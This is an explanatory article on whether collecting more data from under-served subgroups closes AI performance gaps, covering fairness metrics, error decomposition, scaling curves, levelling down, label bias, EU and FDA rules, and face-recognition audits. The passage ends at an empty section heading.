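# Does Better Data Coverage Close AI Performance Gaps Between Groups?

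## What is the claim that better data coverage closes performance gaps?

Most AI systems in use today learn from examples. Developers gather training data, such as chest X-rays or voice recordings, and pair each item with a label, the recorded answer the system should reproduce. They then adjust a mathematical model until its outputs closely match the labels. A system built this way can work well for one group of people and badly for another. Speech software may mishear speakers of one dialect more often than speakers of another, and software that reads X-rays may miss more disease in women than in men. The usual explanation is that the training data included too few examples from the group the system serves badly, and the usual remedy is to collect more.

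### How big is a gap?

A performance gap is a difference between subgroups in how well a system does on a stated measure. A subgroup is any part of the population that shares an attribute, such as sex, age, skin tone or hospital. An invented example shows why the choice of measure matters. A piece of software screens people for a disease. It assigns each person a risk of 3%, 20% or 75%, and flags only the people at 75% for a doctor.

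| | Subgroup A | Subgroup B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People screened | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Ill people given a risk of 75% / 20% / 3% | 150 / 30 / 20 | 50 / 45 / 5 | |
| Healthy people given a risk of 75% / 20% / 3% | 50 / 120 / 630 | 50 / 140 / 710 | |
| Accuracy: share of all people sorted correctly | 90% | 90% | none |
| Sensitivity: share of ill people flagged | 75% | 50% | 25 points |
| AUROC: how well the risks rank ill above healthy | 0.90 | 0.90 | none |
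| Calibration: share truly ill among those given 75% | 75% | 50% | 25 points |

The program is 90% accurate in both subgroups. But the disease is rarer in subgroup B, where a program that flagged nobody would also be 90% accurate.

An ill person would care about sensitivity, and the software misses half of B's cases but a quarter of A's. AUROC shows no gap because it ignores the cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen ill person gets a higher risk than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Of the 50 ill people the software misses in B, 45 get a risk of 20%, which is higher than most healthy people's but below the cut-off. Flagging everyone in B at 20% or more would raise sensitivity there to 95% without any new training data, but it would also add 140 false alarms.

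Calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, differs between the subgroups. Among people given a 75% risk, 75% are ill in subgroup A but only half are ill in subgroup B. A doctor who trusts the score will therefore overestimate the risk for flagged patients in B, even though B is also where the software misses the most disease.

Real systems show the same disagreements. Alluhaibi (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, reviewed 87 publications and found reported sensitivity gaps of 6 to 28 percentage points across sex, age and race on two large chest X-ray collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. A model can have such gaps and still have an acceptable overall AUROC. Alluhaibi also considered pooling five of the primary studies into one estimate, but decided against it because their definitions of disparity could not be combined.

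When a disease is more common in one subgroup than in another, it is generally mathematically impossible for a system to be well calibrated in both and also have equal error rates in both. A gap will therefore usually remain on at least one measure, regardless of the data collected, and a promise to "close the gap" means little without a specified measure.

### What counts as coverage?

Data coverage, defined narrowly enough to make the claim testable, is the number of training examples from each subgroup in the conditions that matter. "Better data" can also mean several other things, which are worth distinguishing.

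Suppose a firm has 100,000 labelled X-rays, 98,000 from subgroup A and 2,000 from subgroup B. Buying another 100,000 from A would double the dataset without changing its coverage of B. Discarding 96,000 of A's images would give the subgroups equal shares but add no information about B. (The way a training set of fixed size divides between subgroups is called its allocation.) The firm could pay radiologists to re-read B's 2,000 images, which might improve the labels, or it could change the outcome it predicts from "a doctor ordered treatment" to "a later scan confirmed the disease", but neither step would add any examples.

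Only new X-rays from B raise coverage of B, and how much they raise it depends on the conditions under which they were taken. Ten thousand images from one scanner in one hospital would greatly increase the number of images from B, but they wouldn't cover the other machines that will be used to X-ray B's patients.

The claim stops being useful if "better data" also includes correct labels, a well-chosen outcome, accurate instruments and realistic conditions. It then becomes nearly true by definition, because almost anything that can go wrong with a trained system is a shortcoming of its data in that wide sense. A hospital with a fixed budget needs to know whether to recruit more patients, pay for second readings or replace a sensor, and "improve the data" could mean any of the three.

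### Who makes the claim, and how strongly?

The strong form of the claim is that adding enough examples of a subgroup will, by itself, close the performance gap. The weak form is that better coverage is necessary but may not be enough.

The best-known short statement of something close to the strong form came from Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, in a Twitter dispute with the AI researcher Timnit Gebru in June 2020. They were arguing about a program that turned blurred pictures of faces into sharp ones and made everyone look white. "ML systems are biased when data is biased," LeCun wrote, and explained that the program had learned from a collection made up mainly of pictures of white people. His statement could also fit the wide sense of "better data", but his explanation is about coverage. According to *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a paper on the concept of algorithmic bias,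 a popular view among AI researchers is that data are to blame and that fixing the dataset is the cure. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) calls this view "a frequent refrain" and disputes it with experiments on data balanced by design.

Longer statements of the claim tend to add conditions. Onuh (2025), writing for the World Economic Forum, argues that health AI trained mostly on data from rich countries leaves out billions of people, and that diverse global datasets are a main part of the solution. The article also calls for local digital infrastructure and fair governance, which would be unnecessary if coverage were enough. The health-equity professionals interviewed for *Perspectives on healthcare artificial intelligence policy from health equity professionals* said good policy *starts* with data, and one proposed that databases carry advisory labels listing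 the populations included.

When Alluhaibi coded the sources of bias that the reviewed publications reported, data representation came first at 38%, followed by algorithmic design at 21% and labels at 19%. These figures count the mechanisms researchers named, not how much of any gap each one causes, so they support the strong form of the claim less than they seem to. The data representation category is also wider than coverage, because it includes how common the disease is in each sample. Coverage may well be over-reported, since researchers can count the people in a dataset far more easily than they can find out which labels are wrong.

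The most careful case for attending to coverage is *Training Data Tell Us a Lot About Whom Health AI Tools Are Likely to Benefit*, a commentary by P. Alison Paprica of the University of Toronto (2025). Paprica starts from the rule of thumb that in machine learning the data, objective and method need to fit one another. If the objective is a tool that works for every subgroup, but the data on some subgroups are biased, incomplete or incorrect, there may be no method that can produce one. Paprica therefore concludes that nobody should expect a health tool to work well for people who are grossly under-represented in its training data.

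Proportionate representation may not protect a small subgroup either. A model tuned for good average performance can still do badly on a minority, because the minority has little effect on the average. Paprica takes this point, known as statistical discrimination, from a technical guide by Accessibility Standards Canada, a federal standards body. Under the guide's thresholds, users may apply a tool with standard precautions if people with a relevant attribute make up more than 50% of the training data. Users should have a human check the tool's decisions if that share is between 20% and 50%, and should not use the tool if it is below 20%.

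Paprica acknowledges that the right numbers depend on the context and the stakes. The more serious problem is that a percentage measures allocation, not coverage. A subgroup with 10% of ten million records has a million examples and fails the test, while a subgroup with 60% of 500 records has 300 and passes. In a population of six equal subgroups, a representative dataset would give each about 17%, and the guide would rule out the tool for everyone.

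The commentary's practical advice is sounder than the thresholds. A hospital considering a tool can compare the training data with its own patients before it pays for a trial. Developers can narrow a tool's stated purpose to the people the data do represent, which at least makes clear who is left out. Paprica also states the limits explicitly: labels collected for another purpose may mislead even where a subgroup is well represented, techniques such as oversampling (using the scarce examples repeatedly in training) may make up for some shortages, and many harms have nothing to do with training data.

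This is the weak form of the claim, stated with its exceptions. Paprica supports it with argument and other people's studies, and reports no experiment of its own. Even the weak form is open to doubt, because a model trained almost entirely on subgroup A may serve subgroup B perfectly well if the disease looks the same on an X-ray in both.

### Why does the wording matter?

Regulators have begun to include data coverage in their rules. The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and medical devices. Article 10, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires training, validation and testing data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose, but it sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". The data must also have appropriate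 statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used and take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting.

Coverage is only one item in Article 10. The article's list of practices that developers must have in place has separate lettered entries for labelling, the assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, and the quantity and suitability of the data. A developer who recruited a representative sample but trained on faulty labels would have met one part of the article and neglected another.

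These requirements for high-risk systems were due to begin applying on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The law firm Cooley says the main reason for the delay is that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late. Cooley also notes that legislators kept a test of "strict necessity" for handling sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. This test affects coverage because a developer who does not know patients' ethnicity cannot count how many patients from each group are in the data.

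In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which asks manufacturers to plan an analysis by subgroup. The subgroups should generally include sex, age, race and ethnicity, disease variables, clinical site and equipment, including the brand of camera, and where relevant the user's skill. A manufacturer needs enough patients for a statistically reliable result only in subgroups for which it makes a specific claim. For the others, "reasonable numbers" are enough. A manufacturer could therefore follow the draft fully and still miss a real gap in a small subgroup.

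The FDA's first recommendation on representativeness concerns the data used to test a device. Good coverage in the test data reveals a gap but does not close it. The agency also warns that a model can go wrong even when its training data are representative, for instance by relying on quirks of particular hospitals when patients from different groups tend to come from different sites. It also asks who annotated the data and how the manufacturer established the "reference standard", meaning the best available truth about each patient.

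Officials sometimes put the matter more bluntly. Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, told a conference in April 2026 that all AI algorithms are required to be trained on data reflecting the intended population (MedTech Dive, 2026). The draft guidance only recommends this, and it has no official standing until the FDA finalises it. That may happen fairly soon. The document was on the agency's lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, but *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that finalising it is now among the top priorities for fiscal 2027.

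### Five explanations for one gap

Suppose the firm with the screening software learns from its clinics that the software failed to flag half of the ill people in subgroup B. The firm may have had too little data from B, the explanation that the Gender Shades audit of commercial face-analysis software made famous. Or the disease may be harder to detect in B. If it shows more faintly on B's X-rays, even the best possible predictor would miss more cases in that group.

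The labels may be wrong because doctors overlooked the disease in B for years, so the records list ill people as healthy. The firm may also have chosen the wrong outcome, predicting something convenient instead of illness, as the makers of some American risk scores did when they predicted the cost of care. The instrument may be faulty, which is why the FDA has separate draft guidance on pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate oxygen in the blood. Finally, the problem may be how the tool is used, if the clinics that serve B set the cut-off differently or have too few staff to act on an alert.

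More X-rays from B would directly address a shortage of data. They would not fix a scanner that misreads, and if B's labels are wrong, they would give the model more mislabeled X-rays.

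## What can more data change in principle, and what can it not?

A model's error on a subgroup has three parts, and extra training examples can shrink only two of them. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) used this split to explain performance gaps, building on a general result that Pedro Domingos published in 2000. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) adapted the split for medicine. The version below comes from that paper, with simpler symbols.

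### The parts of an error

Take a model that predicts the probability that a person is ill, and let its error for that person be the squared difference between the prediction and the truth. The expected error over a subgroup is then

expected error = E[(m − b)²] + E[(ŷ − m)²] + E[(y − b)²]

where

- y is the truth about a person, 1 if ill and 0 if healthy;
- ŷ is the prediction of a model trained on one particular training set;
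- m is the average prediction the same method would give this person over many training sets of the same size, each containing different people;
- b is the best possible prediction, which is the share of people truly ill among everyone in the subgroup whose inputs (the X-ray, say) look the same;
- E[ ] is the average over the people in the subgroup and over training sets.

The first term is the squared estimator bias, where "bias" has the technical sense that the models, on average, miss the best prediction in the same direction. The second term, the estimator variance, is the error that comes from which data happened to be sampled. The third is the irreducible error, which arises because people with identical inputs can have different outcomes.

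Suppose 30% of the people in subgroup B who have a certain faint shadow on their X-ray are ill, so the best prediction for them is 0.30. Half of the possible training sets produce a model that predicts 0.30, and the other half produce one that predicts 0.50. The average prediction is 0.40, so the squared bias is 0.01. The variance is also 0.01, and the irreducible error is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The total error is 0.23, and more data could remove at most 0.02 of it.

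More examples from group B usually reduce the variance. They reduce the bias only if a shortage of those examples caused it, because a model too simple for its task stays inaccurate no matter how many people's data it is trained on. Petersen and colleagues stress that more examples never change the irreducible error.

That last term is irreducible only for a given set of inputs, so whether data can reduce it depends on the kind of data collected. Chen and colleagues treat it as the effect of unmeasured variables. A blood test might show which of the people with the faint shadow are ill, and the best possible error would then fall. The firm would have to add a column to its table, because more rows alone would not lower that error. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that more training data does not always reduce uncertainty classed as "epistemic", though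 people commonly assume it does. In Young's example, all the uncertainty is epistemic by the standard measure, yet no quantity of training data reduces it.

The gap in error between two subgroups is the sum of their differences in bias, variance and irreducible error, which can cancel out. If group A's cases are harder to read but the model was trained on data from far fewer people in group B, the two groups' errors may be equal, and more data from B would then create a gap.

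Chen and colleagues also prove that if irreducible error differs between two subgroups, no model can have equal expected error in both without new information or extra bias or variance. Petersen and colleagues give two reasons why the task may be harder in one subgroup. First, the inputs may be less clear. For example, breast tissue hides part of the chest on a frontal X-ray, and ultrasound images of obese patients tend to be poorer. Second, an unrecorded cause may matter more in one subgroup. Hormone levels, for instance, affect many diagnoses and fluctuate more in women than in men, and older patients more often have several diseases at once.

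### When does a minority subgroup suffer?

Ordinary training minimises the average error over the training set. Suppose group A supplies 90% of the examples and group B supplies 10%. A change to the model that lowers A's error by 0.01 and raises B's by 0.08 lowers the average by 0.001, so training favours the change even though B's error rises eight times as much as A's falls.

But this conflict doesn't always arise. If the same decision rule is best for both subgroups, the model can learn it from A's examples, so its performance on B won't suffer even if B is a small minority.

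Problems arise when the best rules for A and B differ, for instance if a shadow that means disease in A is normal in B. A model has to compromise if it is too simple to hold both rules or if its inputs do not show which rule applies. Ordinary training then produces a rule close to A's. A larger dataset with the same share of each group would not help, and raising B's share would only improve results for B by making them worse for A. Petersen and colleagues recommend a more flexible model if the original is too simple. If the inputs are inadequate, they recommend either adding inputs or training a separate model for each subgroup, though each separate model has fewer examples to learn from.

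A flexible model with informative inputs could learn both rules, but in practice it may not. The training data contain few examples of B, B has little weight in the average, and training makes small local improvements that can stop short of the best solution. Petersen and colleagues think this happened in a well-known set of chest X-ray experiments, where models did worse on whichever sex was in the minority. More data from B is the natural remedy in such cases.

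A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and its last layer makes the prediction from that list. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that the share of training data from a subgroup such as B matters to the extent that these representations differ between subgroups among people with the same true answer. They proved part of this hypothesis, for models that share a fixed representation and differ only in the last layer. Let ε be the largest difference between the subgroups in the probability of any set of representations. Changing the subgroups' shares can then change a subgroup's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy.

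They illustrated this with a model that had to sort red and green handwritten digits into odd and even. Colour is irrelevant to this task, and the red and green digits had nearly the same representations. Accuracy on red digits hardly depended on how many of them were in the training data. The representations of digits below five and digits above five were about twice as far apart as those of red and green digits, and accuracy on each of these two sets dropped sharply as its share of the training data fell.

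The pattern also held on chest X-rays, skin lesions and online comments. Three better-known explanations did not consistently predict the results: that a subgroup was rare in the original training data, that the model performed poorly on it at the start, or that the condition was unusually common or rare in it. This is good evidence against balancing subgroups by default. It is weaker evidence about adding data, because Alloula and colleagues kept the training set the same size and changed only each subgroup's share. Their subgroups were also coarse, such as white and non-white, which can hide a smaller group whose share does matter.

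Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) make a more optimistic argument for data in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*. Modern image classifiers are flexible enough to fit their training data almost perfectly, so their bias is close to zero. Most image collections keep only one label per picture, so the irreducible error is treated as zero. The gap between groups is then entirely a difference in variance, so they advise developers to gather more data for the worst-served subgroup.

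The weak step in the argument is the one about labels, because a picture may not contain enough information to determine the answer even if only one answer is recorded for it. If two patients have practically indistinguishable X-rays and only one patient is ill, a flexible model can memorise both cases during training, but it still cannot reliably tell whether the next patient with such an X-ray is ill. The argument suits a task like spotting eyeglasses in a photograph much better than it suits diagnosis.

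### How fast does a gap shrink?

Chen and colleagues describe a subgroup's error with a curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens:

error = α/kᵝ + δ

Here k is the number of training examples, α sets the size of the error that data can remove, β sets how quickly that error falls as k grows, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Because δ includes any remaining model bias as well as irreducible error, a better model can sometimes lower it even though more data cannot.

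Their three experiments had quite different results. One used 32,561 census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 training examples cut the gap between men's and women's false-negative rates (the share of high earners the model missed) by 40%. The fitted curves implied that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 0.04 in the false-negative rate and 0.08 in the false-positive rate. The false-positive gap was already about 0.08, so more data would not have narrowed it.

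The squared error in predicting a book review's rating from its text was 0.224 for male authors and 0.358 for female authors. Chen and colleagues estimated that more reviews from the less represented gender might remove this gap completely.

The last experiment predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients from their clinical notes. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up 3.4% of the data and white patients made up 71%. Some gaps between ethnic groups narrowed as the training set grew.

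A missing variable may also contribute to the gap in the income data. Among people in executive or managerial jobs, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women but 16% of the high-earning men. In all other jobs the figures were much closer, at 54% and 46%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded variables may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that finer job categories might therefore help.

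The estimated floors are less reliable than the falling part of the curves. Chen and colleagues warn that δ is hard to estimate because the part that data can remove usually makes up most of the error at practical sample sizes. Direct estimates of the irreducible error are no more reliable. For men in the income data, one method put it between 0.10 and 0.19 and another between 0.001 and 0.040, although every method gave men a higher upper limit than women. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), a paper on variance in fair classification, explains that researchers often cannot measure bias or irreducible error directly because the best possible classifier is typically unavailable.

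Esther Rolf and three colleagues extended the curve in 2021 to allow for what a subgroup gains from everyone else's data. In their model,

loss = σ²/kʳ + τ²/nˢ + δ

where loss is a measure of error, k is the subgroup's own number of examples and n is the total for all subgroups. The first term falls as the subgroup's own examples accumulate, and the second falls with any new example, whoever it comes from. The constants σ and τ set the size of each term, r and s set how quickly it falls, and δ is again the floor. All five constants can differ between subgroups.

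Rolf and colleagues found in their experiments that performance on every subgroup improved to some extent as its share of the training data rose, but the best allocation varied by dataset and task and was not always an equal split. They argued that diverse data can also help performance across the whole population.

The curve is hard to fit. Rolf and colleagues reported unstable fits, and when Alloula and colleagues followed the same procedure on chest X-rays, small changes in the data greatly altered the estimates. For one sex, they estimated τ at about 3,137 with a standard deviation of 13,746. They attribute this instability to subgroups whose performance did not improve with a larger share of the data, since a flat line can't be used to estimate how fast a curve falls. For frontal and lateral X-ray views, where the share did matter, the floor was the uncertain estimate. Both floors were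 estimated at 0.000, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 1.6, which are very large for a loss that is usually below one. The model is therefore useful for thinking about data but a poor basis for forecasts, especially of the floor, which determines how much of a gap will remain.

### A gap with a floor

To illustrate the floor with invented numbers, suppose that a subgroup's loss is 2 divided by the square root of its own number of examples, plus a floor of 0.05 for subgroup A and 0.08 for subgroup B. Suppose also that examples from one subgroup don't reduce the other's loss, so the shared term in Rolf and colleagues' model is zero.

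| Examples from A | Examples from B | Loss for A | Loss for B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | 10,000 | 0.057 | 0.100 | 0.043 |
| 90,000 | 40,000 | 0.057 | 0.090 | 0.033 |
| 90,000 | 90,000 | 0.057 | 0.087 | 0.030 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.052 | 0.082 | 0.030 |
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 0.059 | 0.089 | 0.030 |
| 3,000 | 90,000 | 0.087 | 0.087 | about 0 |

The firm starts with 90,000 examples from A and 10,000 from B. Adding 80,000 more from B cuts the gap from 0.043 to 0.030, and the first 30,000 of these account for 0.010 of the 0.013 reduction. After that, expanding both datasets equally lowers both losses but leaves the gap at 0.030, the difference between the floors.

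The firm could narrow the gap a little further by collecting data from B alone. With unlimited examples from B and still 90,000 from A, the gap would be 0.023. But it would be that small only because A had not yet reached its own floor, and more data for A would widen it again.

An equal split of the original 100,000 examples also gives a gap of 0.030, without any new data. B gains 0.011 compared with the start and A loses 0.002, which many people would consider a good exchange. The last row, where the gap disappears, is much harder to defend, because the firm has to discard about 87,000 of A's 90,000 examples and B gains nothing.

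### Levelling down

Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for reaching equality by making the better-off worse off. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that many standard methods for making AI fair do this, usually by adjusting a model's decisions or its training objective.

Their example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers could first move some Black patients whose risk is uncertain from low risk to high risk. This would catch more cancers but also cause more false alarms, and they could continue until the false alarms became unacceptable. If a gap remained, they could close it by moving some white patients from high risk to low risk. The system would then miss more cancers among white patients without helping any Black patients.

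This can happen without any developer intending it. A rule that both subgroups must have the same sensitivity does not specify how high the sensitivity should be, and software that enforces the rule looks for the most accurate model that satisfies it. Changing decisions on uncertain cases reduces accuracy the least, so the most accurate way to equalize sensitivity is often to flag more of these cases in one subgroup and fewer in the other. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example of Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, with slightly more flexible models, they found this pattern for all three fairness measures they tried.

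In that pattern the worse-served subgroup at least gains something, but Zietlow and colleagues found cases in which no group did. They tested existing fairness methods on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and every method lowered accuracy for both the worst-served and best-served groups. The methods enforced equality on training data that the models already fitted almost perfectly, which left little to equalise. The apparent gains in fairness came from models that were less accurate for every group.

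Zietlow and colleagues had more success adding synthetic examples. They blended existing photographs into new ones and added them throughout training for whichever group was doing worst at the time. With four groups and 160,000 real training images, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%.

Levelling down also happens in deployed systems. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed its ad-delivery system to reduce differences in who saw certain ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system improved on its compliance measures but raised costs for advertisers, so fewer people saw the ads for opportunities. Nothing in the settlement's measures prevented this.

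An audit that publishes only the gap can miss such a loss. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) documents real fairness improvements in models that had become worse for everyone. The raw rate of these hidden regressions was 69.9% across all methods, but pairs of ordinary models that differed only in their random starting point had a rate of 55.0%. Nearly all of the excess came from one method, which adjusts the cut-offs.

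Zietlow and colleagues therefore recommend judging a model by its error on the worst-served subgroup instead of by the gap. By that standard, discarding A's data in the worked example achieves nothing, since B's loss stays at 0.087. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose what they call levelling up, which sets minimum rates that every subgroup must reach, such as a minimum sensitivity. Both proposals leave any difference in irreducible error in place, but they don't reward a developer for hiding it.

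Better training methods may add little. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (2023), Wang, Gao and colleagues calculated the best accuracy any model could reach under a given fairness requirement if its developers knew the data distribution perfectly. On standard tabular datasets, the best existing methods already came close to this limit. There was still considerable room for improvement when records had missing values, which suggests that more complete information about each person would help.

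### When the labels are wrong everywhere

So far, error has meant error against the truth, but a firm can measure error only against its recorded labels. Chen and colleagues explicitly leave historical bias in labels out of their analysis. Petersen and colleagues include it, and warn that testing cannot reveal systematic errors that appear in both the training and test data.

In subgroup B, 30% of the people with the faint shadow are ill. If doctors recorded only half of those illnesses, the labels would put the risk at 15%. As the firm collected more data of this kind, the variance would disappear and the model's prediction would settle at 0.15. Because the test labels would omit the same share of illnesses, the measured error would be 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.13, which looks excellent. Measured against actual illness, the model's total error would be about 0.23, including a squared bias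 of 0.0225. That is practically the same as the error of the original small-sample model, which had learned from correct labels.

If the labels contain random mistakes that are equally likely for every patient in B, a model can still learn the right rule, though it may need more examples. Its test results will understate its real performance, because some correct answers will be marked wrong. The firm could then measure a gap between A and B that does not exist, and pay for more data to close it.

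## Has adding data closed the gaps in face and speech recognition?

Face-analysis software is the best-known case of a gap that shrank after companies collected more data. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces in photos as male or female. In two existing test collections, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden.

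A dermatologist gave each person a Fitzpatrick skin type, from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). Dermatologists designed this six-step scale to describe how skin responds to sunlight. Buolamwini and Gebru counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The programs classified 87.9% to 93.7% of the faces correctly, but darker-skinned women, who made up 21.3% of the collection, accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors.

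Poor photographs could have produced the same pattern, because default camera settings often suit lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent poses and lighting and included many people with darker skin and many with lighter skin. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in these portraits and made no errors on anyone else.

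Skin tone cannot be the whole explanation, since Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin may go along with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. This was a guess, because none of the companies disclosed its training data.

### What happened after the audit?

All three companies released new versions within about six months of learning the results. Raji and Buolamwini then repeated the test on the same portraits in August 2018 (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The table gives the share of faces each program misclassified.

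| Company | Darker women, 2017 | Darker men, 2017 | Lighter women, 2017 | Lighter men, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 17.0% |

The gap between the best-served and worst-served subgroups fell from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Overall error also fell, by between 5.7 and 8.3 points, so the companies did not narrow the gaps simply by making accuracy worse for the best-served subgroups. Because both tests used the same portraits, most of the original gap at Microsoft and Face++ can't have been irreducible error.

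The effect of the added data is much harder to determine. Microsoft stressed the diversity of training data when it announced its update, and said it had cut error rates for people with darker skin by up to 20 times. But the company improved the classifier at the same time as it expanded and revised its training and test datasets and began collecting more diverse images, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft retrains facial recognition AI to better recognize gender across skin tones*. Raji and Buolamwini concluded that the separate effects of new data, new algorithms and new training methods remain unclear.

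There is also no good comparison group. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of the darker-skinned women in August 2018. That suggests public pressure mattered, but nobody had tested the two companies' programs on these portraits in 2017, so the programs may have been improving too.

The companies could also have tuned their programs to this test. Nobody had given them the portraits, but *Gender Shades* contains enough information to rebuild the collection. IBM made its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with the 17.0% that Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM had counted only the answers in which its program was at least 99% confident.

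### Classifying a face and matching two faces

Deciding whether a face is male or female is a different task from deciding whose face it is. A sex classifier has two possible answers, and its developers can train it on thousands of examples of each. A face matcher has to work on people who were never in its training data. It computes a similarity score from its internal representations of two photographs, and treats them as showing the same person if the score reaches a threshold.

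A face matcher can make two kinds of error. A false match links two different people, and a false non-match fails to link two photographs of the same person. Unlocking a phone takes only one comparison, but police searching for a suspect compare one photograph with a whole gallery, and each comparison adds another chance of a false match.

*Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a made-up example. Suppose a gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10 million between men. A woman who isn't in the gallery will then match someone in it about 18% of the time, compared with about 0.8% for a man, even though the gallery holds fewer women.

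Progress on sex classification didn't extend to face matching. In 2019 NIST reported testing 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs. In one-to-one comparisons, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

### Whose faces should a developer add?

In *Evaluation of targeted dataset collection on racial equity in face recognition*, Hong, Kohno and Morgenstern (2023) ran a controlled experiment, which the companies' updates were not. They considered a developer who learns that a face matcher does badly on one racial group and can afford a fixed number of new photographs.

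The researchers first trained a model on people from a single group, for example 200 African Americans. They then added people from another group in batches, for example 50 East Asians at a time, and trained a new model from scratch on each enlarged set. For comparison, they added the same number of people from the original group instead. They used three public datasets, and the group names below are the datasets' own.

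| Dataset | Groups | People per group for training | Photographs per person | People per group for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | Asian, Black, Indian, White | 180 | 25 | 20 |
| VMER | African American, East Asian, Caucasian Latin, Asian Indian | 400 | 108 | 24 |
| BUPT | African, Asian, Caucasian, Indian | 5,000 | 18 | 3,000 |

The main trends were the same across three kinds of model. SE-ResNet is a standard 50-layer image network with an added mechanism for weighting its internal features. CenterLoss adds a penalty that makes the model's internal representations of photographs of the same person more similar, while SphereFace makes those of different people more distinct.

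Hong and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, which here is the chance that two photographs of the same person get a higher similarity score than photographs of two different people from the same group. Adding people from any group to the training data raised the AUROC of every group. The scaling model in the previous section allows for this because its shared term lets data from one group improve performance on others.

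The effect on the gap between groups depended on whose photographs were added. In BUPT, the models initially did worst on the African group and best on the Caucasian group. Adding African people narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups. Caucasian people were the only group whose addition widened it, even when the starting set contained none. A developer who chose a group because it was missing from the training data could therefore have widened the gap.

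In every dataset, adding data from the worst-served group helped that group significantly more than adding data from any other group did. Results for the other groups differed between datasets. In VMER, each group gained most from photographs of its own members. In BUPT, photographs of African and Caucasian people helped all four groups, including Asian and Indian people, more than photographs of Asian and Indian people did. Hong and colleagues could not explain the difference. Faces fill more of the picture in some BUPT groups than in others, but the pattern remained when they controlled for this.

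The advantage of own-group data also shrank as the starting set grew. Hong and colleagues added 200 people to VMER training sets of various sizes. The larger the set, the less the added people's group affected results for the group already in it. They had too little data to see whether the effect would eventually disappear.

This is the best direct evidence that covering the right group can narrow a gap in face matching. The experiment is more extreme than most real cases, because each added group was initially absent from the training data. Commercial training sets can also be much larger. Clearview AI, which sells face search to police, has claimed 30 billion images.

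The choice of AUROC is a bigger limitation, because it can hide a gap in error rates when both groups share a threshold. Suppose that in group A, pairs of different people score between 0.1 and 0.3, and pairs of the same person score between 0.7 and 0.9. In group B, pairs of different people are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, and pairs of the same person score between 0.8 and 1.0. AUROC is 1.0 in both groups. But at a threshold of 0.5, the system makes no false matches in A and falsely matches half of the pairs of different people in B.

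NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page of results for one-to-one matching, attributes differences in false matches to one group's scores being higher than another's. Hong and colleagues chose AUROC because the best threshold changed with every training set and because many commercial systems let users set their own threshold. Their results show that added data improved the ranking of pairs within each group, but not whether it would also have evened out false matches between groups at one shared threshold.

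### Why do balanced face datasets leave gaps?

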